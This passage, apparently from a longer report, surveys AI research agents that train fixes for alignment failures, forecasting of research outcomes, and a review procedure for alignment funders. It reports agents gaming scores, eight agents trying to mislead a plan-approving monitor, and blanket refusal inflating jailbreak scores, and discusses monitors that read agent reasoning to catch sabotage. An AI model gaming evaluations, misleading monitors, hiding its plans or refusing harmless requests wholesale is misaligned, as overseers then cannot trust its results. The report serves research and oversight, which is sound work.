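Wen, Qiu and colleagues predicted none of these tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, such as ten across hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught, but it can't know how many it missed. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that current research agents are poor at locating such hacks, so having another agent look for them isn't enough at present. A laboratory that runs a pilot therefore needs a person to read the winning method as well as its score.

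### Ten failures with ready-made tests

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended this approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks already measure. For each kind, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained a small model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks.

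For each benchmark, the score is the share of the distance to perfection that the method closes:

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

The overall result is the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that fails to improve one benchmark scores zero overall. These are the best results:

| Alignment failure | What the model does | Share closed |
|---|---|---|
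| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information it should not | 57% |
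| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The top-scoring method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

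To protect general ability, the researchers rejected any method that made a model clearly worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. A method could still pass if it caused a small loss in these areas or damaged any other skill. The later version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, more carefully describes general ability as "largely" preserved, and its title no longer contains "reliably".

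Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, supplied 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But each person had at most eight hours and never saw a result, while the agents learned from every attempt and reported the best of about 150. Chen and colleagues say this isn't a direct comparison. The result is better evidence for the value of testing many ideas than for who has better ones.

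Chen and colleagues' agents did equally well whether or not they started from a human idea. *Aligning Autoresearch* found that people still play a pivotal role in coming up with ideas, but its agents were creating benchmarks, while Chen and colleagues' agents were improving scores on benchmarks that people had already chosen. This difference may explain the apparent conflict, and it suggests that people may matter most in deciding what to measure.

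A monitoring model flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%) as cheating. Most resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but eight tried to mislead the model that approved their plans. None of the 39 became a reported result.

### What a pilot costs

Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, excluding computing for the experiments, and they paid their human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960. Training 160 small models for half an hour each, at an assumed $3 per hour of computing, would add $240. A full search would then cost about $1,200, as much as one researcher spending eight hours on a single idea.

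Reading proposals also costs money. In the TASTE study by Baig and colleagues, four researchers each spent about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. The table uses a rate of $150 an hour for all human time.

| Activity | Time or scale | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Agents try one training method | 1 of 160 in a search | $8 |
| Four researchers read and discuss one proposal | 40 minutes in total | $100 |
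| Agents search for a fix to one alignment failure | 240 agent-hours | $1,200 |
| A person carries out one research idea | 103 hours | $15,500 |
| Agents search for a weak-to-strong method | 800 agent-hours | $18,000 |

The 103 hours come from the execution study by Si and colleagues. By these figures, having agents try a simple training method costs less than having four people read about it.

The table leaves out the cost of building a test that is hard to game. If two researchers spend a week on that, it costs $12,000, ten times as much as the agents' search. A laboratory can spread this cost across proposals that share a test, so pilots are cheapest for research that resembles what people already measure. For an agenda with an unusual goal, the laboratory would have to pay the full cost of a test for that agenda alone.

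### Forecasting which idea will work

A laboratory that can't afford to pilot every proposal has to choose which ones to test. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether people or models can predict which of two ideas will do better. They took pairs of methods from published papers, removed the results, and asked which method won on most of the benchmarks. For example, they asked which of two jailbreaking methods succeeds more often.

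Twenty-five experts judged 45 pairs of ideas on language-processing topics, with five experts for each pair. The majority picked the better idea 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. The experts were often misled when the worse idea had the more complex mathematics. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and given a tool for finding related papers got 64.4% of the same pairs right. It reached 77% on the full test of 1,585 pairs. Models without this training did about as well as guessing.

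Published papers rarely report that their own new method lost, so a model could score well by picking whichever idea was new. Wen, Si and colleagues found that accuracy didn't depend on which idea was newer. In a harder test, each of 33 pairs compared an unpublished idea from the execution study with an existing method. The system got 21 pairs right (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so the evidence that the system can judge truly new ideas is weak.

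Later work has confirmed that training helps. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a small model on results from public leaderboards. It picked the better idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without such training.

The newest general models also do better than the ones tested in 2025, at least on small problems. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five models to predict how 269 changes would affect a program's score on eight machine-learning tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the direction correctly for 82% of the changes, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variance in the results. The weakest model, Kimi K3, got the direction right 69% of the time. However, the models could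 see the exact code for each change, which a proposal doesn't contain. Each experiment also took at most 15 minutes, so there was little need to forecast its result.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, studied experiments that needed more computing, averaging about 65 hours each on a powerful chip. Claude Opus 5 chose three of 16 candidate experiments. In one set, on training a model to write code, three random choices fell short of the best available gain by 4.16 percentage points on average. Claude's choices fell short by 2.20 points, and by 0.83 when it could read the records of 34 earlier experiments.

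In another set, the weakest of 13 models ranked experiments slightly better with those records than the strongest did without them. A laboratory that wants useful forecasts should therefore keep the results of all its pilots, especially unpublished failures.

### Choosing which pilots to run

Suppose eight of the laboratory's forty pitches have a first step that would work, and the laboratory can afford eight pilots. Choosing at random would find 1.6 of the eight on average. If a forecaster can pick the pitch that would work from a pair 64% of the time, and its scores follow a bell curve, piloting the eight pitches it scores highest would find about 2.6. At 77% accuracy, it would find about 3.8. That is a useful gain, but even the more accurate forecaster would miss about half of the good pitches, so its scores are better for deciding which pitches to pilot first than for rejecting proposals.

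The most promising step isn't always the best one to test, because a pilot is only useful if its result could change the decision. Ignoring false alarms,

expected saving = (chance the claim is false × chance the pilot shows it × cost of the remaining work) − cost of the pilot

Suppose a pilot costs $18,000 and would expose a false claim 80% of the time, and the work that follows would cost $200,000. If the forecaster estimates a 40% chance that the claim is false, running the pilot saves an average of $46,000. If the forecaster estimates a 5% chance, running the pilot loses an average of $10,000, so the laboratory should skip it.

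Chen and colleagues want forecasters for a similar reason. Serious failures may appear only in agents that work for days, and nobody can run hundreds of experiments that long. As with la Caixa's triage, testing a few randomly chosen low-ranked pitches would reveal the forecaster's mistakes.

### When the score goes up and safety doesn't

All of these successes were on well-defined tasks that people chose, and the scores are still proxies for alignment. The agents' own results show how such scores can mislead.

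Chen and colleagues had one team of agents improve a model's resistance to prompt injection using a single benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, and 69.4%, 2.0% and −11.9% on three other tests of the same failure. They repeated the experiment with three teams working on jailbreaks, each with a different benchmark. Every team improved its own benchmark, but the average change on the benchmarks it hadn't seen was close to zero.

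The easiest way to resist jailbreaks is to refuse everything. On one benchmark, the methods that researchers rejected for refusing too many harmless requests had closed 80.1% of the gap, while the acceptable methods had closed 28.6%. A funder who saw only the benchmark results would have judged the pilot a success and chosen one of the rejected methods.

Using several benchmarks helps only up to a point. The researchers also ran audits with Petri, a tool in which one model tries to provoke bad behaviour over a conversation and a judge rates the result from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5. A method from the middle of the agents' ranking scored 5.4 and the winner scored 5.7, so the audit detected no improvement between the middle of the ranking and the top. A method near the bottom scored 8.1, worse than no training, even though its benchmark score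 had improved. The audit is itself a proxy, and the researchers tested only four methods for each of two failures. Even so, a laboratory should be wary of choosing between two agendas because one pilot scored a little higher.

### One agenda, claim by claim

Anthropic hopes that agents doing weak-to-strong research will find methods that work across many subjects. If they do, researchers could use those methods to train agents to evaluate fuzzier work, such as how to scope a research project. Those agents could then help with alignment problems that people can't easily check. This agenda depends on at least six claims.

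| Claim | Could a two-week pilot refute it? | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agents can find a method that closes most of the gap on one task | Yes | 0.97, on test data they could query |
| 2. The method works on subjects the agents never worked on | Yes | 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code for the best method |
| 3. It works on a full-scale commercial model | Partly | No significant gain in one attempt |
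| 4. It works on fuzzy tasks | Only where experts agree on the answers | None |
| 5. A small model teaching a larger one resembles people supervising a more capable AI | No | A matter of judgement |
| 6. Agents trained this way will judge alignment research correctly when people can't | No | A matter of judgement |

A two-week pilot could test the first two claims. In the first week, agents would search for a method using only the chat task. In the second, a person would run the two best methods on mathematics, code and a third subject that the agents had not been told about. The laboratory would write down a stopping rule beforehand, such as stopping if neither method recovers 0.3 on at least two of the three subjects. The pilot would cost about $18,000 plus the researchers' time, and its results could end the agenda.

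The third claim is harder to refute because a failure might only mean that someone adapted the method badly, which is how Wen, Qiu and colleagues interpret their own failure. The laboratory could therefore decide in advance how many attempts to fund.

Researchers could test the fourth claim by hiding the answers to fuzzy questions on which experts agree and checking whether the student recovers them from a weak teacher. Failure would count against the agenda, but success wouldn't show that the method also works on questions that experts get wrong.

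The last two claims are about situations that researchers can't yet create in the laboratory. A weak model's mistakes may be unlike people's. The strong model in these experiments also had no incentive to withhold information, whereas a more capable system might have one. Reviewers can look for such differences and argue about how much they matter, but they can't settle the question with higher scores on the chat task.

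Suppose the laboratory gives each of the six claims a 70% chance of being true, independently of the others. The whole agenda then has a 0.7⁶ ≈ 12% chance of working. If pilots proved the first three claims beyond doubt, the agenda's chance would rise to 0.7³ ≈ 34%, and more work on those three couldn't raise it further. The laboratory might still fund the next project, because a better training method could be useful even if the rest of the agenda fails.

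## A review procedure for alignment funders and labs

Funders of alignment research still choose projects mainly by reading applications and talking to applicants. Their published procedures contain little about AI-written proposals and almost nothing about how often reviewers are wrong.

### What alignment funders do now

The Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK's AI Security Institute with money from governments, charities and AI companies, has published the most about how it reviews proposals. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the institute, describes two stages. In the first, applicants explain the problem and their solution in up to 500 words, the deliverables and timeline in up to 500, and the budget in up to 200. Reviewers then assess whether the project is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team can deliver it. A proposal must meet all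 five criteria, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025).

In the second stage, each shortlisted applicant spends three or four weeks improving the proposal with a research sponsor from the institute. A separate panel assesses the result and a selection board decides. The institute keeps sponsors off the final panel so that they can't argue for projects they helped to shape. This is sensible, but the revised proposal still reflects the sponsor's skill as well as the applicant's.

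The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, according to *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101, about one in eight, and funded 60 of them. It therefore rejected most applicants at the first stage, on the basis of about 1,200 words each, and the published timetable allowed one week for this. The institute now says on its *The Alignment Project* page that applications are closed and that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely.

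Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder in the field. Its technical safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. Open Philanthropy's 2025 *Request for Proposals* asked for a 300-word expression of interest and promised a reply within two weeks. Applicants who passed this stage sent a full proposal and had a short video call, with more discussion for larger grants. The funder aimed to decide within about two months of receiving the full proposal.

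The call covered 21 research areas and set a high bar for three of them. Two of those, conceptual work on AI risk and entirely new agendas for aligning superintelligence, are also among the hardest kinds of proposal to check. Coefficient Giving doesn't seem to have published how many people applied or what share it funded. Applications may matter less to Coefficient Giving than to other funders, since *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of funders, reports that the organization usually finds grants through its own research.

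The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds for the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn. An application first needs a small, quick grant from one of the fund's trusted "speculators", which guarantees it a place in the main round. Evaluators called recommenders then draw a curve for each applicant showing how valuable each further dollar would be, and software converts the curves into grant amounts. Tallinn draws similar curves for how far to rely on each recommender, and in 2025 he could also adjust the final figures. Recommended grants that year totalled $34.33 million, according to the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*.

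The method lets a few enthusiasts fund a project that others would barely support. In 2025, the three recommenders on one track gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute $1,561,000, while the six on the main track gave it $46,000. The gap may overstate how much the two groups disagreed, because extra money helps an applicant less when someone else is already funding it.

SFF's recommenders received about 200 proposals in 2026, up from about 120 the year before. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, one recommender describes being told to spend an hour rating their interest in 150 to 200 applications, or roughly 20 seconds each. They think they read none in full, and say colleagues often worked from AI summaries. The organiser replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, also says there were too many applications to keep track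 of, although he found the new AI tools helpful.

The bulletin reports 89 SFF grants in 2025, so about three quarters of the proposals that reached recommenders that year seem to have received funding. Speculators had already done much of the selection when they decided whom to support, and the fund doesn't seem to publish how many applicants they turn down.

Much less information is available on the Long-Term Future Fund. According to the bulletin, the fund makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects, is in transition, and hasn't posted a payout report in a long time. Current figures on its applications, reviewers and success rate don't seem to be public.

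None of the four appears to have a rule on AI-written applications. The Alignment Project's guidance doesn't mention them, and no question in its clarification document is about them. One of its backers, UK Research and Innovation, has signed the joint British statement on AI use that Wellcome published, but the guidance doesn't say whether that statement applies.

Existing limits do little to stop people from submitting large numbers of AI-generated proposals. The Alignment Project accepts several applications from one person if they are distinct, and warns only that it will reject exact copies. Coefficient Giving also allowed several in its call and urged people to "have a low bar" for applying. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) allows only one application per round. Its organiser defends its long application form on the grounds that a shorter one would bring in more low-effort applications,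 but that argument is getting weaker because a model can fill in a long form almost as easily as a short one. Lightcone Commons, a new funding platform that uses SFF's method, asks only four questions and lets evaluators ignore applications outside their field.

### Sixty agendas and money for six

Suppose a funder receives 60 short AI-generated agendas for alignment research and can support six. The seven steps below illustrate one way to choose, drawing on evidence about reviewers, AI models and pilots. Nobody has tested the steps together, and the numbers in the example are invented unless they have a named source.

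### Step 1: Record where each agenda came from

For each agenda, the funder records which model wrote it, what prompts and papers the model received, how many drafts it wrote, and who or what chose among them. Reviewers don't see the record until they have scored the agenda.

The number of drafts matters because selecting from more drafts inflates the winning scores more. In the TASTE study, Baig and colleagues kept three proposals out of every 80 drafts. If the selecting model's scores have a reliability of 0.2, the top-scoring draft of four will score about 1.0 standard deviation above the average, and the top-scoring draft of 80 about 2.4. On average, only a fifth of either lead reflects better quality, and the rest is luck. Reviewers should therefore give little weight to a high score from the selecting model, especially if it chose from many drafts.

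The record also shows which agendas came from the same model and prompt, and so probably share assumptions. It misses anything the submitter leaves out, such as drafts from an earlier session. The funder can check for omissions by rerunning a few of the recorded prompts. If the new agendas look nothing like the submitted ones, the record is probably incomplete.

### Step 2: Remove duplicates and check prior work

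A model can reword an agenda in seconds, so rejecting exact copies isn't enough. The funder also restates each method in plain words and compares the restatements. Sixty agendas make 1,770 pairs, so a model can do the first comparison and a person can check the pairs it flags. The funder then uses the same restatements to start searching for earlier work.

Suppose this finds five agendas that repeat others in the pile and three that repeat finished research without giving a reason. The funder then attaches the closest earlier papers to each of the remaining 52, so that reviewers don't disagree merely because one of them knows the literature better.

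The search can miss work in another field, and it can't find a laboratory's unpublished failures. At the 24% rate that Gupta and Pruthi found, about 14 of the 60 proposals would take much of their method from earlier papers, so a search that turned up only one or two would probably have missed some.

### Step 3: Separate testable claims from judgements

Take an agenda that proposes to catch dangerous plans by reading an AI agent's written reasoning. It might depend on three claims:

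1. A monitor that reads the reasoning catches more sabotage than one that sees only the agent's actions.
2. The reasoning stays readable after further training.
3. A more capable agent that wanted to hide its plans would still write them down.

An experiment could refute the first claim within weeks. The second can be tested on today's models and training methods, but not on future ones. The third is a judgement, and if it is false, the agenda is worth much less.

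A model from a different developer can draft the list of testable claims and judgements for a person to check, who also writes down a result that would count against each claim and the best reason to doubt each judgement. This catches agendas whose experiments could all succeed without supporting the conclusion.

This step misses any premise that the agenda's author, the second model and the checker all take for granted. Two people can test the step by splitting the same ten agendas independently. If they often name different central judgements, the lists aren't yet reliable enough to use. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research has to infer safety from indirect measures, so a list with no judgements is also suspect.

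### Step 4: Score alone, then discuss in pairs

Reviewers follow the procedure of the TASTE study, scoring each agenda alone and then revising their scores after a discussion with one colleague. There, four researchers each spent 2.5 hours on a batch of 15 proposals. Sixty documents make four batches:

4 batches × 4 researchers × 2.5 hours = 40 researcher-hours

Eight researchers in two teams of four could finish in five hours each.

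Full agendas would take longer to review. The proposals in the study were 200–250 words, whereas the human proposals Baig and colleagues started from averaged about 700. If review time rose in proportion to length, 60 agendas of 700 words would take about 125 hours. An agenda that connects several projects may take even longer, because reviewers also have to judge the connections, and nobody has timed that.

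Funders and labs shouldn't choose between proposals on the basis of small differences in score. Among strongly confident judgements on proposals written for different questions, researchers from the other discussion pair agreed 64% of the time when the scores differed by at least one point, and 79% when they differed by at least two. This implies that they agreed only about 61% of the time when the gap was exactly one point. Baig and colleagues also recommend giving researchers proposals from their own narrow areas.

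Discussion between two reviewers can correct misreadings and fill in missing knowledge, but it can't correct a mistaken belief they share. Step 5 tests for some of these shared mistakes. A simpler warning sign is that a pair's final scores nearly always match the more senior reviewer's initial scores. The funder can check for this only if it keeps the scores from before the discussion.

### Step 5: Plant agendas with known answers

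Before the review starts, an organiser who isn't a reviewer adds eight documents to the 52, bringing the total back to 60. Four describe finished but unpublished projects, two that worked and two that failed, as if they were still proposals. The other four are copies of real agendas with a serious fault added, such as a test that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. For each of these, one team reads the original and the other reads the faulty copy, so the organiser can measure how often reviewers catch the fault and how often they report it when it isn't there. The reviewers know that some documents were planted, but not which ones.

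Four readers review each of the four faulty copies, which gives 16 chances to catch a fault. Suppose they catch nine, or 56%. With so few readings, the true rate could easily be anywhere from a third to three quarters. After five similar rounds, the range would narrow to about 45–67%, though it would be somewhat wider because readings of the same fault aren't independent. The finished projects give even less information in one round, but over several years they would show whether high scores go to work that succeeds.

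The results are most useful alongside the reviewers' agreement on the ordinary agendas.

| | Reviewers catch most planted faults | Reviewers miss most planted faults |
|---|---|---|
| High agreement | Scores are usable, though a shared false premise may remain | Reviewers probably share a blind spot or are responding to the writing |
| Low agreement | Reviewers see the faults but weigh them differently, so the funder should set clearer priorities | Scores are mostly noise, so pilots and chance should decide more |

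The top right cell is the dangerous one because a funder that measured only agreement would think its panel was reviewing well. If 80% of reviewers' preferences match but the reviewers catch only three of the 16 faults, the funder should bring in other reviewers before it funds pilots.

Planted faults can't measure errors that nobody has recognised yet, such as a wrong theory of how AI systems behave.

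### Step 6: Pilot the best twelve

The twelve best-scoring agendas each get a small test of the claim whose failure would do the most damage. Piloting twelve, twice as many as the funder can support, makes up for some of the reviewers' errors. Suppose a single reader has a reliability between 0.09, roughly the level in the TASTE study before discussion, and 0.2. Four independent readers then have a combined reliability of 0.28 to 0.5. If quality and errors both follow a bell curve, this is how many of the six truly best agendas out of 52 would survive:

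| Choice | Reliability of 0.28 | Reliability of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fund the six with the highest scores | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Pilot the twelve with the highest scores | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Pilot twelve at random | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Whether the additional good agendas win depends on the pilot results. The funder writes down in advance what result would end each agenda, withholds some test data from the agents, and has a person read the winning method. A few agendas will have no claim that a short experiment could refute. For those, the funder could pay an outside researcher to spend two days arguing against the agenda's central judgement.

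A pilot can expose a method that doesn't work, but it gives little evidence for or against claims about future systems. If all twelve pilots succeed, the tests were probably too easy or the agents found a way around them. The funder can also pilot one agenda drawn at random from the other 40. If the randomly drawn agendas do as well as the chosen twelve over several rounds, reading the proposals did little to improve the selection.

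### Step 7: Stage the money, draw among ties and limit shared premises

Suppose the funder drops three agendas because of their pilot results. Of the nine that remain, two stand out in both review scores and pilot results, and reviewers can't rank the other seven. The funder supports those two and four of the other seven, chosen by lottery.

It also limits how many winners can depend on the same untested premise, say to two. It draws agendas one at a time and skips any that would break the limit. Suppose each premise has a 70% chance of being true. If all six agendas share one premise, there is a 30% chance that they all fail together. If they rest on three independent premises, with two agendas on each, the chance is 0.3³, or about 3%. The expected number of agendas with a true premise is 4.2 either way.

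The limit can exclude a better agenda in favour of a weaker one. It also works only if the funder notices which premises are shared, and Bowkis and colleagues say that people are bad at judging whether a body of research is broad enough. The limit has failed if one new finding undermines several grants that the funder had filed under different premises.

The Alignment Project is a partial model for the staged payments. It normally pays monthly, after the work is done, based on milestone reports. A milestone such as delivering a benchmark can be met even if the agenda's main claim is false, so at least one milestone should test that claim. Researchers who would lose their income if the test failed have a reason to make it pass, so the funder could promise a few more months of pay after an honest negative result. If no grant ever stops early, the stages are probably a formality.

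### What the procedure costs

The table uses $150 for an hour of a researcher's time. Only the 40 hours of scoring come from measured timings.

| Work | Assumption | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for duplicates and prior work | One hour for each of 60 agendas | 60 | $9,000 |
| Separate claims from judgements | Half an hour for each of 52 | 26 | $3,900 |
| Prepare planted documents | Two hours for each of eight | 16 | $2,400 |
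| Score and discuss | Timings from the TASTE study | 40 | $6,000 |
| Run twelve pilots | $1,200 to $18,000 each | mostly AI agents | $14,400 to $216,000 |

The steps before the pilots take 142 hours and cost about $21,300. Building good tests for the pilots would cost extra, perhaps more than running them. This expense would be reasonable for six grants of £500,000, which is within the Alignment Project's usual range, but not for six grants of $5,000, the smallest that the Long-Term Future Fund makes. A funder of small grants could keep the first two steps, have two people score each proposal separately, and treat the grants themselves as pilots.

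### What a laboratory can see and a funder can't

A lab that generates its own agendas has better evidence for judging them than an outside funder does. It can read the logs, count the discarded drafts, inspect every attempt an agent made, and rerun experiments. It also has unpublished failures, which are ideal for step 5. An outside funder may get only the finished agenda and a short account of how a model produced it.

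A lab has an interest in the outcome when it reviews alignment agendas. An agenda that seems to work may let it release a more capable model sooner, or confirm that its plan for automating alignment research is sound. Its reviewers may also have built the agents whose work they are judging. The lab could at least copy the Alignment Project's rule and keep anyone who helped develop an agenda off the panel that makes the final decision.

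Outside funders are more independent, though not completely. The Alignment Project's backers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and its guidance lets each funder score applications by its own criteria. OpenAI has said its contribution won't influence which projects win, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. A funder could make such assurances easier to believe by publishing who scored each application and which reviewers had ties to a company that would benefit.

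A funder considering a lab's agenda should ask for the complete record from step 1, including failed attempts and the number of times agents submitted answers to a scoring system. It should also ask to choose a few experiments at random and have someone outside the company rerun them using the same model. If the lab has good reason to withhold some logs, for example because they contain security details, an outside reviewer could read them on the lab's premises. If that is impossible, the funder should treat the results as unconfirmed and fund only a replication.

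The laboratory should ask the funder to write the planted faults, hold test data that the laboratory's staff and agents have never seen, and keep a dated copy of the stopping rules, because the laboratory can't credibly do these things for itself. It should also ask how many planted faults the funder's reviewers catch, since an independent panel can be just as easy to fool as an internal one.
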